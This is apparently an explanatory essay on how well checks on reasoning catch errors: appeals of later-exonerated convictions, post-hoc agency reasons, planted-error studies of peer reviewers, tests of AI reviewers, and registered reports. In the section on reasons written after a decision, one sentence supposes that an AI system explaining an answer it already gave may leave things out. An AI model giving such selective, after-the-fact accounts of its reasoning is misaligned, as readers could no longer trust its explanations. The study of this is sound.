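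The other evidence may also be weaker than it looks. In 1994 a New York court found "overwhelming evidence" that Jeffrey Deskovic was guilty, citing his own incriminating statements and autopsy findings that matched them. DNA later cleared him. A federal court was impressed that Earl Washington seemed to have confessed to details of a murder without prompting, but he was innocent too. Garrett (2008), in *Judging Innocence*, points out that an innocent man could not have known unpublished details unless the police had told him. In the trial record, the details appeared to come from Washington, so judges who relied on it took them as proof that he had been there.

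### How innocent people fared on appeal

Garrett studied the first 200 people in the United States whom DNA tests cleared after conviction, between 1989 and April 2007. Courts had convicted all of them of rape or murder. The cases offer a rare chance to measure how well a check on reasoning works, because researchers now know the answer that the judges lacked at the time.

Courts had issued written decisions on appeal in 133 of the cases, and they reversed 18 of those convictions (14%). The 18 included the convictions of seven of the 12 people sentenced to death, whose cases courts reverse unusually often. For each of the other 121 cases, Garrett randomly picked a comparison case with the same charges, from the same state and period, in which nobody had done a DNA test.

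| | People later cleared by DNA | Comparison cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed, excluding death sentences | 11 of 121 (9%) | 12 of 121 (10%) |
| A court held that an error was harmless | 32% | 26% |
| A court accepted a claim but held the error harmless | 16% | 11% |
| A court called the evidence of guilt "overwhelming" | 10% | 8% |

In the last three rows, the figures for people cleared by DNA include those under sentence of death.

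Courts reversed slightly fewer convictions in the first group than in the comparison group, and described the evidence as overwhelming slightly more often. If appeals were good at picking out innocent people, courts should have reversed many more convictions in the first group. Neither difference means much, because the groups are too small to rule out a true difference of several percentage points. Some people in the comparison group may also have been innocent, but if courts were good at telling innocent people from guilty ones, it would take a great many such cases to make the results for the two groups this similar.

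The 9% understates how many innocent people appeals help, because Garrett's group excludes anyone who won an appeal and went free without a DNA test. But of the 18 people whose convictions were reversed, 12 went before new juries and were convicted again.

The system failed on several kinds of claim. Sixty of the 133 argued that no rational jury could have convicted them, and only one won a lasting reversal that way. Twenty-nine complained that the police had used suggestive methods to get a witness to identify them, and sixteen claimed to have new evidence of innocence. None of these claims succeeded.

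These results follow fairly directly from the standards of review. Mistaken eyewitnesses had helped to convict 79% of the 200, and a judge applying the sufficiency test has to assume that the jury was entitled to believe them. The results also count against the idea that the people who saw the witnesses were better placed to judge, because the juries in these cases saw them and believed witnesses who were wrong.

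Some errors were visible in the testimony itself. At the trial of Jimmy Ray Bromgard in Montana, a forensic expert testified that the chance of two people having indistinguishable head hair was one in a hundred, and that the chance was the same for pubic hair. He multiplied the two figures and told the jury that the odds of both matching were about one in ten thousand. He had made up the figures. Multiplying them also assumes that people with similar head hair are no more likely than anyone else to have similar pubic hair. A reader could have asked for evidence for the figures and for this assumption without knowing whether Bromgard was guilty.

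Garrett obtained 33 transcripts in which an expert compared hairs, and found improper testimony in 21 of them. Of the 77 people with written decisions who had been convicted partly on forensic evidence, only 25 had challenged that evidence on appeal. Many defendants could not afford their own expert. Appeal judges mostly consider the objections that the parties raise, so a bad argument can remain in the transcript for years without any judge examining it.

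Judges sometimes noticed that a case was weak. Eleven of the 18 reversals concerned unreliable evidence, and in 19 cases at least one judge dissented from a ruling against the prisoner and said the prosecution's case was weak.

More recent figures suggest that the later stages of review have become harder for prisoners. Garrett reports that federal courts granted about 1% of prisoners' petitions for a further review before Congress restricted such reviews in 1996. In a study of petitions filed from 2000 onwards, the rate was one in 284, or about 0.35%. The number of known wrongful convictions has also grown beyond the original 200. The National Registry of Exonerations, which includes people cleared without DNA, had counted more than 3,500 by the end of 2024.

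### Is finding innocent people the job of an appeal?

Defenders of appeals can reply that Garrett is judging them by the wrong purpose. The trial decides what happened, and the appeal is meant to correct legal errors and keep the law the same in every court. An appeal court's ruling on what a statute means binds lower courts, so one careful reading can prevent mistakes in thousands of later trials. A rule against hiding evidence from the defence may protect innocent people in the same way, and this benefit would not appear in a count of reversals.

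This explains well why appeal judges review the law afresh and leave the facts alone, but it does not fit the harmless-error rule, under which they regularly form a view of the facts. In half of the 133 cases, a court referred to the prisoner's guilt. Garrett complains that strong evidence of guilt can excuse a violation of the Constitution, while evidence of innocence gives a prisoner almost no grounds for a claim. It is hard to see why guilt should justify upholding a conviction after a flawed trial unless guilt is the appeal court's concern, in which case the court should answer for getting it wrong.

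Larry Holdren's case shows the imbalance. An expert at his trial wrongly linked him to hairs from the scene. DNA testing had contradicted the expert by the time a federal appeal court ruled in 1994. The judges held that the discrepancy was "at most harmless error", but further tests later cleared him.

Judges have sometimes claimed more for their work than this reply does. In 1993 Justice Sandra Day O'Connor defended society's confidence in criminal trials by saying that the Constitution offers "unparalleled protections against convicting the innocent". Anyone who is reassured in that way by a failed appeal is treating it as evidence of guilt, and Garrett's comparison suggests that it is very weak evidence.

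### Reasons written after the decision

Chenery stops lawyers from inventing reasons once a case reaches court, but it does much less about officials who decide first and then write an explanation for the record. The SEC's second written opinion would look much the same whether the SEC had honestly reconsidered the case or had looked for arguments to support the result it already wanted.

The car safety rule raises a similar doubt. It changed direction under three Transportation Secretaries. One suspended it in 1976, the next imposed it within months of taking office, and the third reopened the question in early 1981, citing the car industry's difficulties. Cowen, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers' Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co*, notes that the last change followed the election of a president from another party. The agency, however, explained it in terms of how many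 people would wear seatbelts. Justice William Rehnquist, who wrote the partial dissent, saw nothing wrong with a new administration weighing costs and benefits differently. That seems right, but an agency that changes its mind for political reasons has an incentive to present those reasons as technical, and judges who mean to defer to its expertise will then be deferring to a political choice.

A reason written after a decision can still be a good one if its premises are true and support the decision, whatever the writer's motives. But the motives matter because the writer also chooses what goes into the record. An official who has already decided can leave out an inconvenient study, or describe only the alternatives that are easy to reject. A reader who checks only whether the stated premises support the conclusion won't notice the omission unless it is as obvious as the one in the airbags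 case. An AI system that explains an answer it has already given may leave things out in the same way.

One sign that a stated reason is genuine is that the decision changes when the reason fails. The SEC's decision stayed the same, while the car safety rule came back in another form. This is only a rough guide, since a decision may stay the same because a second reason was always enough to support it, and the Department of Transportation had a new Secretary by the time it issued the replacement rule.

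Judges occasionally examine whether an agency's stated reason was its real one. In 2018 the US Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the next census would ask people whether they were citizens, and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The explanation was coherent, and the Supreme Court thought the evidence could support the decision. But documents disclosed during the lawsuit showed that Ross had wanted the question since taking office, and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. In 2019 the Court found, five to four, that the stated reason was contrived. Challengers seldom obtain such documents, because courts normally let them see only the record the agency compiled.

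## How many errors do peer reviewers catch?

Scientific peer reviewers, who recommend whether a journal or conference should accept a manuscript, also work from what somebody else chose to include. *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, an article on misprinted statistics, points out that reviewers seldom have the data or computer code and would not realistically have time to check them.

Reviewers don't normally see the analyses that researchers ran and discarded. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and researchers test it on 20 unrelated outcomes. There is a 64% chance that at least one result will pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If the paper reports only that outcome, a reviewer will find nothing wrong with the argument.

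Finding errors is also only part of a reviewer's job. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the 2021 review form for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers assessed each paper's originality, quality, clarity and significance, scored it from 1 to 10, and rated their own confidence. The "fairly confident" option included the statement "Math/other details were not carefully checked".

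### Planted errors

Researchers measure how many errors reviewers catch by inserting known mistakes into a manuscript and counting how many the reviews mention. Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Reviewers did no better when the researchers hid the authors' names or asked for signed reports. Those who didn't know the authors' names may have been more lenient, with about half the odds of recommending rejection, but that estimate is imprecise.

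Baxt and colleagues (1998) sent reviewers at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* a made-up report of a migraine drug trial containing 10 major and 13 minor errors. The 203 who reviewed it found about a third of the major errors. The central question in any check of reasoning is whether the conclusions are supported, and 68% of the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the paper's conclusions.

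The largest of these experiments involved 607 reviewers for the BMJ, another general medical journal. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) planned to send each reviewer three papers over several months, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%.

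The reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error. In a medical trial, researchers assign patients to treatments at random so that the groups are alike at the start. If somebody can influence who gets which treatment, healthier patients may end up in one group, and a difference in results no longer shows that the treatment worked. A reader can find this flaw in the description of the methods without knowing whether the treatment works.

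Training helped only a little. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter et al., 2004) compared BMJ reviewers who attended a one-day workshop, studied materials at home or had no training. On the next paper, the workshop group found 2.96 major errors on average and the home-study group 3.14, compared with 2.13 for the control group. About six months after the training, the advantage was no longer clear. Of the workshop attendees who gave an opinion, 81% thought their reviews would improve. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and similarly concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

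### Did reviewers stop at the first fatal flaw?

Some reviewers may have found a fatal flaw, decided to recommend rejection and stopped reading, as Schroter and colleagues acknowledge. The counts could be unfair to these reviewers, but early stopping does not seem to be the main reason the counts are low. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no such reason to stop, yet they found fewer errors than those who did. More than 60% of the BMJ reviewers who recommended rejection had noticed the biased randomisation, compared with less than 40% of those who did not.

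Baxt and colleagues found the same pattern among the 199 reviewers who made a recommendation:

| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 15 | 17% | 12% |
| Revise | 67 | 30% | 22% |
| Reject | 117 | 39% | 25% |

The pattern is what one would expect if finding errors leads reviewers to reject a paper. Some reviewers who recommended rejection may have stopped early, and could perhaps have listed more errors if asked for all of them. But stopping early can't explain why reviewers who didn't recommend rejection missed so many. Schroter and colleagues thought all their test papers deserved rejection, yet at least 30% of reviewers did not recommend rejecting the first paper.

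The test conditions may also have affected the results. The BMJ reviewers knew they were taking part in a study and were not paid, so they may have made less effort than usual, or more. Some discovered that the papers were altered versions of published ones. A few of these reviewers assumed the papers must be good, while others looked harder for errors. The published results don't show how often reviewers criticised something that was correct.

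Journals normally use more than one reviewer. If three reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of finding each error, together they would find 64% of the errors. The true figure is probably lower, because some errors are harder to spot than others, so reviewers tend to find the same ones.

Arthur rates the whole process more favourably in *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ*. Arthur read the published reviews, editors' comments and authors' replies for 12 articles, and gave the process a median score of 4.5 out of 5 for detecting and managing errors in the studies. It scored only 2 for questioning the beliefs behind the studies, such as whether a diagnosis describes a real condition. The study is small, and because Arthur planted no errors, it can't show what the reviewers missed.

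### Would a second committee decide the same way?

NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. In the second experiment, in 2021, the committees did not know that another group was reviewing the same paper. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the first experiment, and Beygelzimer and colleagues analyse the second.

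| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected if they had accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

Repeating the review would therefore have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. The committees did better than chance, since a second committee choosing at random in 2021 would have rejected 77% of the papers that the first one accepted. They agreed even less on which papers were best. One committee recommended 29 papers for special presentations and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

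The 2021 figures slightly overstate how often the committees agreed. They include 118 papers that the authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews, and these count as agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed on 27% of papers.

Much of the disagreement was about how good a paper was, not whether its argument held up. The organisers later showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews and received feedback on 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of the answers, the member called the paper borderline. In 45% the member stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. But sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. Four papers that one committee had accepted were eventually rejected for flaws the organisers considered fatal.

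Agreement would not have shown that the reviewing was good, either. Two committees that miss the same mistake will agree with each other.

### Checks that ignore the hypothesis

Some mistakes are visible in the printed numbers alone, and a computer can look for them even if nobody knows whether the study's hypothesis is true.

A program called statcheck checks the p-values in papers. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Papers usually print it beside a test statistic, which measures how far the data depart from what we would expect without an effect, and the degrees of freedom, which depend on the size or layout of the data. These two numbers determine the p-value, so the program can recalculate it and compare the result with the printed one.

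*(Errors in statistical tests)3* mentions a paper that printed a chi-square statistic as 1.70 when the correct value was 1.07. If the test had one degree of freedom and the paper reported the correct p-value of 0.30, statcheck would flag a mismatch, because a statistic of 1.70 gives a p-value of 0.19. The mismatch would not show which number was wrong.

Nuijten and colleagues (2016), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology*, used the program statcheck to check p-values in articles from eight major psychology journals. Half of the articles that used significance tests contained at least one p-value that did not match its test statistic. In one in eight, a mismatch might have changed whether a result counted as statistically significant. Reviewers had approved these articles, evidently without redoing the arithmetic.

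The GRIM test, which Brown and Heathers (2017) introduced in *The GRIM Test*, checks whether a reported average is possible. It works when the individual answers are whole numbers. Suppose a paper says that 17 patients rated their pain from 0 to 10 and that their average rating was 4.33. The 17 ratings must add up to a whole number, but

4.33 × 17 = 73.61.

Seventeen whole-number ratings cannot average 4.33, because a total of 73 gives an average of 4.29 and the next possible total, 74, gives 4.35.

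The test doesn't show what went wrong. The authors may have mistyped the average or invented it. They may also have miscounted the patients, since 18 ratings that add up to 78 do average 4.33. The test also provides no evidence about whether the treatment relieves pain.

GRIM works best on small groups. With 17 people, only 17 of every 100 two-decimal averages are possible, so the test would catch about 83% of averages made up at random. With 50 people it would catch half, and with 100 or more it would catch none. Of the 71 psychology articles that Brown and Heathers could test, about half contained at least one impossible average.

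Both checks can miss the errors that matter most. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* argues that misprinting a chi-square value does little harm, because nobody is likely to use that number again. But misprinting a relative risk of 1.07 as 1.70 would turn a 7% increase in risk into a 70% increase, and another researcher might then use the figure in a public policy analysis. Statcheck would miss this error because it does not examine relative risks.

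### AI reviewers and planted errors

AI systems can look for a much wider range of errors, and several groups have tested them with planted errors. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) tested the system they had built for AAAI-26, a large AI conference. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used papers from eight subject areas, including econometrics and genomics. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used ten psychology papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used 15 papers each from astrophysics and machine learning.

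| Test | Papers | Planted errors found by the best system | Found by at least one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biswas and colleagues | AI | 64% | Not reported |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Eight subject areas | 72% | 83% |
| Litvak | Psychology | 71% | 93% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Astrophysics | 71% | Not reported |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Machine learning | 81% | Not reported |

These rates are roughly two to three times those of the medical reviewers, but the comparison isn't fair. None of the four groups gave its planted errors to human reviewers as well, and the rates depend heavily on how difficult the errors are to find. The models found Litvak's first errors so quickly that Litvak replaced them with subtler ones. At the other extreme, some of the "subtle" errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted were just typing mistakes.

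Instructions also affect how many errors models find. Zubeldia and colleagues compared a one-sentence request for a referee's report with a 978-line prompt that gave detailed instructions for finding errors. On the astrophysics papers, the longer prompt raised the detection rate of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 12% to 37%, and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 from 37% to 53%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found about 60% with either prompt. *FLAWS* (2025) cites a similar result from 2023, in which GPT-4 found more flaws when asked to look for errors than when asked to review the paper. Human reviewers might also find more if editors asked them only to look for errors.

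The models tested date from mid-2026 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better, but not necessarily. In Litvak's test, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 of the 100 errors and the older Opus 4.6 caught 59, although a gap that small could be due to chance.

Pooling the systems' reports helps because different systems often miss different errors. But seven of Litvak's errors, all of them omissions, were missed by every system. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and had reported every measure they took. Without those statements, a careful reader should ask whether the researchers had tried many analyses and published the best one. None of the AI systems' reports raised this possibility. In the dispute over airbags, the Supreme Court could see what the agency had left out because the rule the agency was cancelling mentioned airbags.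 A deleted sentence leaves no such clue, so a reviewer has to know what a complete paper would contain.

AI reviewers also tend to miss claims that misrepresent another paper. In the astrophysics papers, a system called Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, found 47% of these errors, and no other system found more than 27%. Skepthical has to download and read the cited papers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, could have downloaded them but never did. On the machine learning papers, several systems did at least as well as Skepthical without reading the sources, probably because the models had already learned that literature in training.

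### How often are AI reviewers wrong?

A reviewer who objects to every sentence will find every planted error, so a detection rate means little without a count of false alarms. Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 found the most planted errors, 71, but it made 512 comments on ten papers, and nobody knows how many of the other comments were right.

*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) prompted three freely downloadable models to judge whether published articles contained "clear errors". All three flagged most articles. Gemma 3 27B flagged almost all of them, and GPT-OSS 120B flagged over 90% of the articles in six of the eight journals. Some of the articles no doubt had errors, but a checker that flags nearly everything can't help an editor choose between papers.

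Zubeldia and colleagues got more encouraging results with stronger models. They ran the systems on the original papers, without planted errors, and for most systems less than 10% of the reported errors were clearly false. The leading systems' objections to the mathematics were false much more often, at 30% for the astrophysics papers and 67% for the machine learning papers. However, other AI models and software made these judgements, and no person checked them.

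In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. They considered 92% of the criticisms from the top-rated human reviewers correct, compared with about 82% to 86% of those from three AI models. Among the correct criticisms, they rated those from the AI models as more significant on average. The AI models also matched or beat the lowest-rated human reviewers on correctness, significance and evidence. Comparing AI with only the top-rated people probably makes human reviewers look better than they are on average, and these figures don't show how many errors the human or AI reviewers missed.

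### Reviews that people like

The AAAI-26 conference tried AI reviewing on a much larger scale. Its system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under $1 per paper. Editors and authors received the AI reviews alongside the human ones. Biswas and colleagues then asked authors and committee members to rate both kinds of review, and received 5,834 responses.

Respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage, 0.67 points on a five-point scale, was in identifying technical errors. Respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to make technical errors of their own and to dwell on minor issues. Overall, 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

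These ratings are weak evidence about how many errors the system caught. Authors can judge whether a criticism is correct, but neither they nor editors can count mistakes that nobody noticed. Responding was also voluntary. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did, possibly because the reviews contained no score or recommendation and so gave authors less cause to resent them. Only 14% of the committee members who responded said that an AI review had changed their view of a paper.

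Nguyen and colleagues collected opinions from users of OpenAIReview, a free public tool that had reviewed 1,100 papers. Users gave its comments 1.44 likes for every dislike, so about four in ten votes were negative. Most complaints were about false alarms and trivial points. The votes help show whether the comments were worth reading, but they don't show which errors the tool missed.

A readable review can leave out errors that the system has found. The AAAI-26 system examined each paper in five stages, then combined the findings into one review and revised it. Of the planted errors about the significance of a paper's results, the stage specialising in significance found 53%, but the finished review mentioned only 45%.

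## What changes when a study is judged before its results are known?

Reviewers usually read a study's results along with its methods, and they may go easier on the methods when they like the results. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested this on 75 reviewers for a psychology journal that promoted the use of rewards to change behaviour. Critics had argued that children rewarded for an activity lose interest in it once the rewards stop. Mahoney made up an experiment on this question in which some preschool children received toy prizes for solving puzzles.

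Every reviewer got the same introduction and methods. In the favourable version, the results suggested that rewards did no harm. The unfavourable version swapped the rewarded children's data with data from children who were given the same puzzles but no prizes. Other reviewers saw ambiguous results or none. The 67 reviewers who replied rated the paper on scales from 0 to 6.

| Results shown | Reviewers | Methods | Scientific contribution | Recommendation | Noticed an error |
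|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 12 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Unfavourable | 14 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| None | 14 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Ambiguous, favourable discussion | 13 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Ambiguous, unfavourable discussion | 14 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

The error in the last column was an accident. The methods section described dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Ten of the 14 reviewers who disliked the results noticed the error, but only three of the 12 who liked them did. Both sets of reviewers are small, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20.

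Reviewers who saw no results were as generous as those who saw favourable ones, but they were not especially good at spotting the error. However, they had one fewer clue, because they did not see the results section, which gave data for 12 children. Hiding the results may remove a source of bias without making reviewers read more carefully.

Emerson and colleagues (2010) ran a larger test, which EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* summarises for journal editors. They sent a report of a made-up trial to 238 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals, and 210 returned reviews. Each reviewer received one of two versions, which differed only in whether the trial found a difference between treatments. Publication was recommended by 97.3% of those who read the positive version and 80.0% of those who read the other. Reviewers of the positive version also found fewer of the planted errors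 (an average of 0.41, against 0.85) and scored the identical methods section higher (8.24, against 7.53).

In the earlier tests with planted errors, finding errors seemed to lead reviewers to reject a paper. Emerson's experiment randomly assigned which result each reviewer saw, so it shows that a paper's result can also affect how many errors reviewers find.

A surprising result can be a good reason to doubt a method, so reviewers are sensible to search harder for errors when they see one. In 2011 physicists measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and a loose cable turned out to be part of the cause. But searching less hard when a result is welcome does harm, because errors then survive in the papers that readers are most inclined to believe.

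It is less clear how much this bias affects what journals publish. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* compared submitted manuscripts and estimated that positive results raised the odds of acceptance by 30%, with an uncertainty range from a 13% reduction to nearly double the odds. The study therefore neither establishes a bias nor rules out a large one. An experiment at a 2015 psychology conference, described in Discover, found a smaller effect than most earlier experiments, perhaps because its participants were unusually aware of the problem.

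### How a registered report works

In a registered report, the journal decides whether to publish a study before the researchers collect the data. *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes the procedure. If some psychologists wanted to know whether a short nap helps people remember a list of words, the journal would accept or reject their study before they tested anyone.

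1. They submit their question, hypothesis, methods and planned analysis. The plan says how many people will take part and whether to exclude those who fail to fall asleep.
2. Reviewers criticise the plan and the psychologists revise it. A reviewer might ask for the comparison group to rest quietly, since otherwise any benefit could come from rest and not from sleep.
3. The journal accepts the paper in principle. It promises to publish whatever the result, provided that the psychologists follow the plan and interpret the results in line with the evidence.
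4. They usually register the approved plan in a repository, then run the experiment.
5. They submit the full paper. Reviewers check whether they followed the plan and whether the evidence supports the conclusions, but cannot reopen the debate about the hypothesis or methods.

The journal can still reject a study as badly conducted if it fails a quality check specified in the plan. In a study of whether naps improve memory, for example, people should remember more words from a list they studied three times than from one they studied once. If they don't, something is wrong with the memory test, and its result for naps means little. The outcome of such a check must not depend on whether naps work.

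The second review rarely stops a paper. Chambers edits registered reports at three journals, none of which had rejected one at that stage. *Editorial Perspective*, an article on mental health research, reports that *Cortex*, the first mainstream journal to offer the format, rejects about 10% of registered reports at the first stage, compared with about 90% of its ordinary articles.

A reviewer who discovers a flaw in the approved method at the second stage can point it out, but normally the authors only have to discuss it in the paper. This ban on reopening the debate protects authors from reviewers who start looking for faults because they dislike the result, but it also means that a journal will sometimes publish a study its editors know is flawed, unless everyone agrees that the error is severe.

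### Hiding the result from different people

In results-blind review, which at least 13 journals offer, authors submit a finished study but withhold the results until the journal has accepted the paper on its question and methods. This avoids the months of delay that a registered report can add before the research starts. But reviewers can't improve a study that is already over, and the authors may have tried many analyses before choosing which to describe.

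In blind analysis, researchers hide the result from themselves. A physics experiment involves many small decisions, such as which measurements to discard. Physicists who can see the answer may keep checking for mistakes while it looks wrong and stop as soon as it looks right. The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago, measured how fast particles called muons wobble in a magnetic field. Two people outside the team set its main clock to a frequency they kept secret, so nobody analysing the data could calculate the true rate. The team learned the frequency only after settling its methods.

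Many researchers simply preregister, which means putting a dated plan in a public registry without any review or promise of publication.

| | Do the researchers know the result when they fix the analysis? | Do reviewers know it when they judge the methods? | Can reviewers improve the design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered report | No | No | Yes |
| Results-blind review | Yes | No | No |
| Blind analysis | No | Usually | No |
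| Preregistration alone | No | Usually | No |

Researchers can combine these methods. Chambers and Tzavella recommend blind analysis within registered reports when the data are too unpredictable for a detailed plan.

### Fewer hypotheses succeed

Three comparisons found fewer positive results in registered reports than in ordinary articles, as we would expect if ordinary publishing favours positive results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each psychology article. *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (O'Mahony, 2023) covered psychology and health, and counted partly supported hypotheses as successes. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) covered sport and exercise science.

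| Hypotheses supported | Registered reports | Ordinary articles |
|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues, first hypothesis | 44% (71 articles) | 96% (152 articles) |
| O'Mahony, average share per article | 46% (140 articles) | 78% (241 articles) |
| Tsai and colleagues, first hypothesis | 70% (10 articles) | 86% (59 articles) |
| Tsai and colleagues, all hypotheses | 54% (41 hypotheses) | 79% (162 hypotheses) |

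A simple calculation shows why 96% is suspicious. Suppose half of the hypotheses that researchers test are true. If each study has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of finding one that doesn't exist, the share of positive results will be

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 5% = 47.5%,

which is close to the figure for registered reports. Even if every hypothesis were true, the share could reach 96% only if the average study had a 96% chance of detecting its effect. Many psychology studies are far too small for that. Some negative results must therefore have gone missing from the ordinary articles, or turned into positive ones on the way to publication.

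Registered reports also seem to be better in other respects. Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to review papers drawn from 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary articles, matched by lead author or journal. The registered reports had higher average ratings on all 19 criteria. The advantage was large for rigour and overall quality, but too small to distinguish from chance for novelty and creativity. Reviewers who were neutral or sceptical about the format gave ratings similar to those of other reviewers, though the team could only partly disguise which papers were registered reports.

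Chambers and Tzavella also cite attempts to recalculate published results from the authors' data and code. These succeeded for 57% of 35 registered reports in psychology, compared with 31% of ordinary articles in an earlier study. Approving a plan in advance evidently doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the later calculations.

### Would these authors have done better work anyway?

Authors choose whether to submit a registered report, so the format may attract people who were already careful. It may also attract riskier hypotheses, since authors know the journal will publish the study even if the hypothesis fails. About half of the hypotheses in published registered reports come from replications, which often fail. All of this could lower the share of positive results even if the format doesn't change how anyone works.

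Matching articles helps only partly, because articles from the same journal can still differ in their authors and hypotheses. O'Mahony compared each registered report with two ordinary articles from the same journal and period, and found a smaller gap than Scheel and colleagues did, although the two studies counted hypotheses differently. Soderberg and colleagues accounted for some differences between authors by including ordinary articles from the same people, but a researcher may still reserve registered reports for better-planned projects.

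The case for registered reports probably doesn't rest only on fixing the plan in advance. *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, by Pick, Takola and colleagues, reviews the evidence and finds only one study that separated plain preregistration from registered reports. In that study, the rate of null results differed by one percentage point between preregistered and other studies. This suggests that the review of the plan or the promise to publish matters more, although many preregistered plans may have been too vague to constrain anyone.

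A randomised trial would settle more, and Nosek (2022) proposed one for registered reports in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*. Center for Open Science's *The Registered Revisions Project* describes trials of a smaller change. When reviewers ask for new data or analyses, half of the authors submit a plan for the extra work and can have their paper accepted before doing it. The pilot had randomised only 24 manuscripts by the end of May 2025. SIPS's *Characterizing Research on the Uptake, Impacts, and Process of Registered Reports* (2026), a review presented at a psychology conference, still describes the evidence as limited but finds signs of better reporting and study quality.

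### When researchers depart from the plan

A plan limits researchers only if somebody compares it with the paper. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports that Peter Clayson and colleagues examined 385 preregistrations and registered reports for studies that recorded electrical activity in the brain. Of the 92 that had led to published papers, only 15 had fully followed the plan. Clayson thinks that in most of the other cases researchers lacked the time to report small changes, and were not being dishonest. His own study was a registered report, and the paper lists its departures from the plan.

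Departing from a plan can be the right decision, for instance when equipment breaks or an assumption about the data turns out to be false. *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report* advises authors to report every change, and to ask the editor about any that could affect the conclusions. If readers don't know about a change, they may mistake an analysis chosen after seeing the data for a planned one.

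Reviewers can check whether a paper departed from its registered plan without knowing whether the hypothesis is true, but many don't. Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *RegCheck*, cite a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had examined a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. They have built an AI-assisted tool that compares the plan with the paper. The user chooses what to compare, such as the sample size, and the software finds the relevant passages in both documents. A language model then judges whether they agree. The tool quotes the passages word for word, so the user can check that judgement without searching for them. Cummins and colleagues are still evaluating the tool's accuracy.

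A 2023 paper on replication shows how long a false claim of preregistration can last. Protzko and colleagues, who included prominent advocates of preregistration, published "High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable" in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They had repeated 16 studies that used large samples, preregistration and other rigorous practices. According to Spiegeloog, a psychology magazine in Amsterdam, 86% of the replications succeeded and effects averaged 97% of their original size.

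The paper stated that its own analyses were preregistered too. Joe Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer disputed this in a critique. *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (Jessica, 2024) reports that the journal investigated for more than seven months before retracting the paper in September 2024. According to the retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), the measures and analyses behind the title's claim were not preregistered. The journal also objected to the "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". The authors accepted that they had misdescribed what was preregistered but disputed the journal's other concerns.

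The retraction removes one argument that rigorous practices make findings more replicable, but it does not show that they fail to. A registered report would have made the mistake easier to catch, because the second round of reviewers could have compared the paper with an approved plan.

### What a good plan cannot fix

Even an approved plan can leave room for interpretation. If it predicts only that naps will "affect memory", almost any difference can count as support. O'Mahony expected registered reports to state their hypotheses more clearly than ordinary articles, but on average 69% of the hypotheses in a registered report were clearly identifiable, compared with 68% in an ordinary article.

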